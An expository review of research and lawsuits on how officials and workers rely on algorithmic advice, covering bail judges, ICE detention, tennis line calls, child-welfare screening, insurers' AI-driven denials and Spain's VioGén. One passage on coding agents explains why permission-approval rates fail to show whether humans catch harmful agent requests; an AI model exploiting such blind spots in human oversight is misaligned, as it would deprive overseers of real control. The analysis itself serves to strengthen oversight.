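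No published experiment appears to have varied how much damage an error would do inside a real organisation and recorded whether its employees checked the AI more or less. The managers who reviewed documents in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's were professionals, but neither experiment varied the harm. Nyilasy and colleagues compared high and low harm in their bank scenarios, but measured only blame. Haduong and Smith mention a study by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz of managers under the pressure of responsibility, but it asked the managers how they would behave and did not observe them at work.

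An insurer could run such an experiment by planting the same error in otherwise similar claims for €500 and €50,000, and recording which files its reviewers opened and which errors they caught. It would need to keep the penalty for a missed error the same for both. Otherwise, reviewers might check the larger claims more carefully only to avoid a larger penalty.

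## Records of real decisions made with algorithmic advice

Most participants in the experiments made decisions about invented people or played for small bonuses. Court and agency records show what officials did when their decisions could put someone in jail, but rarely why they did it. Officials also tend to receive a new prediction and a new recommendation on the same day, so researchers can't tell which one changed their decisions. In Kentucky, though, judges had the prediction before they received the recommendation.

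### A new recommendation based on an old prediction

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. After each arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer also calculated a risk score between 0 and 24 from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. The score predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). The tool was a checklist based on a statistical regression, much simpler than most current AI.

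In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without making them post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law didn't change how officers calculated risk. A defendant with ten points was rated moderate before and after it, and judges could find out the rating in both periods. If judges began treating such defendants differently starting in June 2011, a better prediction can't be the reason.

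The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only about a third of cases. To match the judges' practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

### Two theories of what a recommendation does

Albright tests two explanations. One is that a recommendation matters only because it gives judges information about the defendant's risk. If so, the law should have changed nothing, because judges already had access to the risk level. The other is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

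In her model, $P_m$ is the chance that a defendant released without money bail misbehaves, and $c_m$ is the damage this does to the judge's reputation. $P_d$ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $c_d$ is what the judge loses by jailing someone. The judge requires money when

$$P_m c_m > P_d c_d.$$

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and a bad release harms the judge ten times as much as jailing someone does. She then requires money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If being able to point to a recommendation halves the harm to her from a bad release, her threshold rises to 10%. The second theory predicts more lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

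This corresponds to a lower $F$, the blame for following a wrong output, in the override condition. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations as defaults, $O$, the blame for a wrong override, rises instead. Either change makes the judge less willing to override.

### What the judges did

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases, although the table with her main results lists 142,466. Her first method compares changes in bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk ones. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everybody in June 2011 would affect both groups and cancel out. Lenient bail rose by about 16 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, from a starting level of 31%, an increase of about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

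Her second method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after the law only the first came with a recommendation. Even before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the cut-off. They heard "moderate" for defendants below it and "high" for those above it, who also more often had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The extra 6.2 percentage points are Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect on cases near the cut-off, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail for defendants with 14 points.

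The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level in their phone call, where before they could leave it out. Some judges may therefore have been reacting to a prediction they hadn't heard before.

To estimate how often judges had already heard the risk label before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The "low" label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond equally to the label whenever they hear it, they had heard it in about 80% of cases before the law. Albright then subtracted the largest effect that the newly heard labels could have had, which left 4.6 of the 6.2 points. Her main result is therefore that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

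That range covers uncertainty about how strongly judges reacted to the labels but not uncertainty about the 80%, so it is not a margin of error. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the two-point difference behind the 80% was not statistically significant.

Another check avoids the problem by looking only at defendants who faced just a misdemeanour charge and had none of the risk factors on the checklist. A judge can easily see that such a person is low-risk without an algorithm. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%. Together, these results are strong evidence that the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions.

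### Whether the recommendation gave judges cover

Albright thinks that judges became more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame. She says in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But she didn't measure blame. Her data don't include complaints, newspaper stories or lost elections, and nobody asked the judges what they feared.

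Albright offers anecdotes instead. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had gone against the risk assessment. The New York judges had to obey the law, though, so they had a better excuse than Kentucky's judges did. The newer abstract of Albright's paper no longer mentions liability and says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

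That wording allows other explanations. After the law, judges had to give a reason for requiring money but not for following the recommendation. Giving a reason takes only a few words, but that may be enough to make the recommendation the default for a judge deciding a case in minutes over the phone. This extra effort is the penalty $d$ on every override in McLaughlin and Spiess's extended model, and it would apply even if no judge worried about blame.

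Judges might also have felt obliged to respect the legislature, which had just told them it wanted fewer people in jail. An insurer's fraud score doesn't have a legislature's authority, so a claims reviewer might respond much less to a recommendation than these judges did.

Judges may instead have learned something about risk from the recommendation. They knew that a defendant was "moderate", but not what chance of misconduct that meant. Because the law recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants, judges could have inferred that the chance was fairly low. Albright's first theory leaves out this possibility. Such an inference could explain part of the effect near the cut-off, but it is a poor explanation for the misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges presumably already knew to be low-risk.

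Judges' behavior before elections provides some indirect support for the idea that algorithms give decision-makers cover. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny evidently affects how judges use an algorithm, but a judge who fears a scandal would want to jail high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm's recommendation.

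The Kentucky effect may not have lasted. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied the state's reform before Albright did, found significant changes in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases, and the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and very large differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations. More lenient bail need not mean many more releases, because some defendants can pay money bail and go home. If judges changed how they set bail because the recommendations gave them cover, it is puzzling that they returned to their old habits, unless they found that the recommendations protected them less than they had hoped.

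### When the tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change. Its officers use a risk-assessment tool when they decide whether to detain immigrants facing deportation. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security told reporters that the change was made to align the tool with an executive order on border security (Defense One, 2018).

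*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers were only slightly more likely than before to override that recommendation. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

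Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

This looks like the pattern that McLaughlin and Spiess expect when only bad releases attract blame, but it is harder to interpret than the Kentucky result because ICE changed several things at once. ICE altered the tool's flight-risk scores, so the prediction changed along with the recommendation, and Hausman can't separate their effects. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and some cases that would previously have gone to a supervisor now received a recommendation to detain.

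ICE officers also answer to the people who changed the tool. A Kentucky judge could ignore the legislature's recommendation at no obvious risk to her job, while an officer who kept releasing people would have been defying the agency's new policy. Officers may have taken the missing option as an order. Hausman describes the episode as a policy change that ICE carried out through software. It is good evidence that an employer can change its staff's decisions by changing the tool's recommendations, but poor evidence that the officers over-trusted the tool.

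### When following the algorithm would have been better

Neither study shows whether officials who followed the recommendations made better or worse decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason.

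Out of every 100 defendants, the algorithm recommended detaining about 16. Nine of those 16 went free before trial, while ten of the other 84 stayed in jail. The city therefore jailed about as many people as the algorithm recommended, but the algorithm had not recommended detaining most of the people who were jailed.

To tell whether judges chose better than the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Some defendants released by a lenient judge are therefore similar to those a strict judge jails, and their behaviour shows roughly how much misconduct the strict judge prevented. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm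 at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't score badly just for releasing more people.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. A typical judge in this city would have done better by following the algorithm more often.

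The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, but the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the less accurate judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

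These findings concern how well judges rank defendants by risk. They don't show that the algorithm's cut-off for detention was right, because that depends on how much harm one thinks jail does. Judges could also have aims other than preventing missed court dates and new arrests, although the law in this city didn't allow this. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages.

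Unlike the ICE officers, the judges also followed risky advice more readily than cautious advice. They overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and only 12% of recommendations to release. The law directed them to release most defendants, so they probably treated release as the ordinary choice and detention as the one that needed a reason. The recommendation may still have influenced them, because the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, although the risk score changed there too.

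Workers can sometimes tell when an algorithm has gone wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. A technical fault had made the screening tool display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family that could show a score made no sense. The judges' algorithm was working properly, so its mistakes were harder to spot.

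### What approval rates leave out

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court that monitored only those rates could not have told them apart. The same problem affects records from coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software. These agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. A company can easily count how many of these requests its programmers approve. A high approval rate might suggest that the programmers have stopped reading the requests, but the rate alone cannot show whether they have.

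Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A programmer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. One who reads every request and rejects the ten harmful ones has a rate of 99%. A third, who rejects ten requests at random, also has a rate of 99% but will probably approve all ten harmful ones. The rate barely distinguishes the first programmer from the second and doesn't distinguish the second from the third.

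A programmer may approve a bad request without over-trusting the agent, because she knows that she can undo the change in seconds or that the agent is working on a copy of the files, where it can't do any harm. Under the checking condition, she then has no reason to check. A rejection is ambiguous too, since she may have changed her mind about what she wanted.

The approval rate also depends on which programmers still receive permission requests. If those who trust the agent most turn the requests off, their decisions disappear from the record, and the rate could fall even as reliance on the agent rises. To learn whether people are checking, a company would need to know which requests were bad and whether people rejected those in particular. It could test this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, much as Yin and colleagues propose for other work.

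### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Line judges in professional tennis call the ball in or out without any advice. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of about 3.6 millimetres, then shows the whole stadium where the ball landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used records from 698 men's matches to examine how this public correction changed the officials' first calls. Hawk-Eye was already recording some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could identify mistakes in both periods.

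Officials began to call "in" on more of the balls that landed closest to the line. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Officials seem to have shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, probably because that mistake is easier to put right. If Hawk-Eye overturns a wrong "in" call during a rally, the player who hit the ball loses the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so when it is overturned, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a new argument in front of the crowd.

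The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between matches.

| | First calls wrong, before challenges | First calls wrong, with challenges | Corrected after a challenge | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" | 5.61 | 6.19 | 2.09 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" | 8.28 | 6.27 | 1.35 | 4.92 |

When players could challenge calls, about a third of mistaken "in" calls were reversed, compared with about a fifth of mistaken "out" calls. If officials had only wanted to avoid being overruled, they should have made fewer mistaken "in" calls. They made more, which suggests they cared about the consequences of a reversal as well as its likelihood. This fits the reasoning behind the override condition, in which people lean towards the mistake with milder consequences for them.

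After adjustment for differences between matches, the officials made about 1.1 fewer mistakes per 100 calls when the machine could catch their errors. That drop could easily be chance, and it gives no sign that they became careless overall. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, their mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the matches without challenges are mostly earlier ones. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Changes within matches still suggest that Hawk-Eye affected officials' calls. After it reversed a call, officials became less likely to repeat that kind of mistake on later close balls, especially if the reversed call was "out". The study can't show whether human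 reviewers with the same power to embarrass officials would have had the same effect.

An employer that uses AI to audit decisions could similarly change which mistakes its workers make. Suppose an insurer's system re-examines every claim after a reviewer decides to pay or hold it. If the system reverses a hold, the customer gets the money a few days late. If it reverses a payment, somebody has to ask the customer for the money back, and the reviewer may have to explain herself. She could avoid those conversations by holding more claims. Her total errors might stay the same while more honest customers waited for their money.

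## Interviews, surveys and case reports from workplaces

Decision records don't include people's reasons, so researchers have asked recruiters, bank staff and child-welfare workers how they treat an AI's advice. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth may also reveal how one employer measured its staff against a prediction. Workers' accounts can be unreliable, because a worker may not know why she let a prediction stand, or may not want to admit it.

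### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues combined an experiment with interviews to find out whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to protect people's fundamental rights. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

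The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" AI ignored both characteristics.

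Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and neither influenced them much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by accepting every recommendation from either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

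The AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI that tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. An AI can therefore make decisions more discriminatory even when people reject its advice almost as often as they take it, because many small effects in the same direction add up.

Some professionals may have cared about fairness and still treated the two AIs equally, because a desire to earn more could have offset that concern. The generic AI was more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85% by the researchers' estimates, so professionals who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow it, while those who disliked discrimination had reason to prefer the other.

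### Thirteen people who put the company first

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

This motive for accepting a recommendation has little to do with the AI. A recruiter might follow a discriminatory recommendation because she thinks it serves her employer's goals, even if she considers it unfair. Better information about the AI's accuracy wouldn't change her mind, but a new company guideline might. She also need not fear punishment. The volunteers described what they thought their job was, and the published findings don't mention punishment.

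The professionals who admitted they would put the company first were probably being candid, since people discussing discrimination with European Commission researchers have a reason to present themselves as fair. But 13 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness" without mentioning how few the researchers interviewed.

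The volunteers were more willing to accept an AI's support for trivial decisions than for important ones, which matches the choices students made in the experiments by Filiz and colleagues. The volunteers also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Child-welfare workers and a score that decides by default

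Call screeners at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked with a risk-scoring tool since 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the same tool's faulty scores in the county's records. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine of the screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022).

When someone reports a family, a call screener collects information and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the child will later enter foster care. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, investigation is mandatory unless the supervisor goes through an override process.

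The county has set the software to follow some predictions by default. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a paper by the county's human services department, the default decision is "screen in" for very high scores and "screen out" for scores of 12 or below if all the children are at least seven years old. Supervisors can override these defaults, and the department reports that they regularly do.

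The workers said they overrode scores because of information the tool didn't have. In one case the score was high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the workers opened an investigation because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. They also distrusted high scores for families with many earlier reports, since separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a dispute.

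The last example shows how staff can learn where a tool's errors are likely to be. The county had deliberately told them little about how the score worked because it feared they would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. So they taught themselves by betting on the next score and discussing surprising ones across their desks. If they were right about repeated reports, they knew which files to examine closely, which makes checking much less work. However, nobody had confirmed their theories, and a wrong theory would lead them to override good scores.

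Kawakami and colleagues list four influences on how much workers relied on the score, and treat one of them, organisational pressures and incentives, as separate from trust in the technology. A worker could believe that a score was wrong and still have a reason to let it stand. The mandatory threshold gives supervisors one such reason, because agreeing with a score of 18 requires nothing extra, while disagreeing means going through the override process. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, this is a penalty on every override, including the correct ones. Kawakami and colleagues left even the anonymous participant codes off a few sensitive quotations so that nobody at the office could work out who had spoken, which suggests they thought workers might face consequences for speaking frankly.

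Time may also matter. The two supervisors the researchers watched made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six and a half minutes. That is enough time to read a case report but not to make many phone calls.

These 13 people worked in one office, and most of them had a researcher beside them asking them to think aloud, which might have made them more careful. But their accounts fit the records, which show that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Staff in Allegheny County seem to accept the score more because it is the default and overriding it takes effort than because they believe in the AI, since many of them were sceptical of it.

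Child-welfare caseworkers also ignored risk scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found this by analysing word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* A decision that agrees with a mid-range score may therefore do so by coincidence. An employer that wanted to know how far its staff relied on a score would learn more from cases with extreme scores.

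### Surveys of unchecked use

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* lists among the study's key findings that many people "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)" and that many make mistakes in their work because of AI (56%).

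The wording doesn't specify how often people do this. An employee who once pasted an unchecked figure into an email and one who never checks anything could both agree that they have relied on AI output without evaluating it. Desmarais (2025), reporting on the survey for Euronews, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work. That describes a general habit, and the 66% figure doesn't show whether most employees have it.

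The 66% may describe only employees who intentionally use AI at work. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports that 58% of employees do, so in that case the figure would equal about 38% of all employees.

Self-reports could err in either direction. Some people will be embarrassed to admit that they didn't check, which makes the figure too low, while others may report a single lapse as if it were typical. The figure for mistakes includes only the ones people noticed. Someone who never checks an AI's output will discover few of its errors, so the most careless users may report the fewest mistakes.

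People who don't check AI output don't necessarily over-trust it. Someone who asks an AI to shorten an email to a colleague may reasonably send the result after a glance. To identify over-trust, the researchers would have needed to know how accurate the output was, how much harm an error could do and how long a check would have taken. The survey also covered AI in general, and using a chatbot to write a report differs from signing off a prediction that an employer provides.

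Trust in AI seems to explain only part of the unchecked use. In the survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% relied on AI output without evaluating it. The first figure covers the public and the second concerns work, so they may describe different groups and don't prove that the same people distrust AI and rely on it anyway. Saving time is the obvious alternative motive, but the headline figures don't show people's motives or whom they blamed for the mistakes. Wiles and colleagues came closer to the question of blame in their study of AI agents on organisation charts.

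### Nursing stays and the 1% target

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns much more direct pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients to predict a length of stay and discharge date. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for people over 65.

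Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. They also allege that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections, whether or not a patient needed more care. They cite an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which interviewed staff, for both claims.

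A 1% target would leave almost no room for judgement. For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target might instead have applied to the average of an employee's cases. If she had 50 such patients, their predicted stays would total 1,000 days, and she could exceed that total by ten days. One patient with an infection who needed ten more days would use up the whole allowance. She could then keep another patient longer than predicted only by discharging someone else earlier than predicted.

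Discipline of this kind is the extreme case of McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty on overrides. If the discipline were harsh enough, an employee would follow the prediction whatever she thought of it, and would have no reason to check it. If the allegations are true, discipline explains the acceptance better than workload or belief in the AI, and training staff to be more sceptical would not help.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the 1% target, the discipline and the error rate. Each denial is about a sentence long, as is normal in such documents, so the filing doesn't explain what targets, if any, the company did set. In the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth,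 said nH Predict is not used to deny coverage. The spokesperson said qualified physicians make those decisions and the tool only helps care providers and families plan a patient's recovery.

If that is right, the employees weren't deferring to a prediction, and the case isn't an example of over-trust. But both accounts could be partly true. Coordinators with targets to meet could have recommended ending stays on the predicted day, and physicians could then have signed every denial, as the company maintains.

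### Why 90% is not the error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that the company knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that has spread widely on social media. They base it on appeals, alleging "upon information and belief" that patients who challenge a denial succeed more than 90% of the time. The figure therefore covers only denials that patients challenged.

They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so their success rate can't be assumed to hold for everyone else.

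The 0.2% doesn't describe nH Predict either, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of 2021 plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. Figures for Medicare Advantage are far higher. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The US health department's inspector general found in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* that, for nursing facility requests from June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals.

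The table shows that each set of figures provides little information about the denials as a whole. It is based on the assumption that a denial was wrong if the appeal succeeded and correct if the appeal failed.

| Out of 10,000 denials | Appealed | Overturned | Never appealed | Share of denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' figures | 20 | 18 | 9,980 | 0.2% to almost 100% |
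| Medicare Advantage, all advance requests (2023) | 1,200 | about 960 | 8,800 | 10% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admission (June 2024) | 1,800 | 1,710 | 8,200 | 17% to 99% |

Even a complete count of wrong denials wouldn't give the AI's error rate, because it would leave out the approvals. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of the nursing-facility requests it handled. If all those denials had been wrong and every approval right, 14% of its decisions would have been wrong, not 90%. Denials are also decisions, whereas the tool predicts a number of days. Measuring its accuracy would mean comparing that number with the time patients needed.

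Appeal and denial rates still suggest that naviHealth made bad decisions. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, and naviHealth denied requests more often than insurers that handled requests themselves (11%) or other contractors (9%). The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. But these figures concern admission to a facility, not length of stay, and the inspector general's summary doesn't mention nH Predict, so they don't show what caused the bad decisions.

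A wrong denial might cause an employee little trouble, because if patients leave 82% of denials unchallenged, she never hears about most of her mistakes. An extension beyond the predicted date, by contrast, would appear in her figures at once.

### What the court has decided so far

No court has ruled on whether the targets or the discipline existed. UnitedHealth points out in its answer that the court has dismissed most of the original claims. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. These claims depend on the wording of the insurance plans, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's.

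On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. The performance evaluations and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors are the most useful for understanding why employees accepted the predictions. If a coordinator's evaluation or bonus depended on how closely her patients' stays matched the predictions, these records should show it. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for all employee disciplinary records, so they may find the targets easier to prove than the dismissals.

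The latest steps have been procedural. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The judge also asked both sides to propose new dates for the later stages, so the previous timetable may change. That timetable, set by Elkins (2026) in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

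### Who made the decision

The contract claims give UnitedHealth a strong reason to insist that people decided, because the company kept its promise to patients only if physicians, rather than nH Predict, made the decisions. But if physicians made them, any wrong denial was a physician's mistake. Optum's statement doesn't blame any physician, and the company may simply be describing how it works. Still, an employer that defends an AI-assisted decision this way moves responsibility towards the employee who signed it, even if she followed the AI to protect herself from blame.

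The plaintiffs are suing three companies over the denials. They have not named any coordinator or physician as a defendant, although they left room to add up to 50 unnamed defendants. For now, the employer bears the enforceable accountability to patients. If the plaintiffs are right about the discipline, employees were also accountable to their managers for departing from the prediction.

### Denials at one a second

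A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna suggests a different reason for acceptance, which is lack of time. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. If the allegation is accurate, the doctors had no time to read the medical files, so they would have accepted the software's results even without fearing discipline or trusting the software much.

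The remedies would also differ. Abolishing a 1% target would let a coordinator act on an existing suspicion that a patient needs more care, but it would not help a doctor who has never opened the file. That doctor would need fewer claims, or a system that presented them one at a time.

### Low scores and domestic violence

The consequences of the two mistakes are reversed in Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. A low score can mean less protection, and a woman may be killed after she is given one. The killing is public, and journalists and judges can look up the score, whereas an insurer rarely hears about a patient who went without care and didn't appeal.

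A killing after a low score doesn't by itself prove that the score was unsound or that an officer should have overridden it. If 50,000 women have low scores and their true risk of being killed is one in 5,000, about ten would be killed even if every estimate was accurate. To show over-trust, an investigator would have to find something in the file that should have led the officer to raise the score, such as a recent threat with a knife, and then check how often the same warning appeared in cases where nothing happened.

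Fear of blame is a poor explanation for why officers accept low scores. An officer who accepts one may face an inquiry if the woman dies. Raising a score unnecessarily leads to some extra patrols and phone calls, and hardly anyone will know that they weren't needed. An officer who wanted only to avoid blame would raise low scores at the slightest doubt and almost never lower a high one. Officers who let doubtful low scores stand more likely believe them, have no time to question them, or have too few colleagues to protect everyone whose score they would raise.
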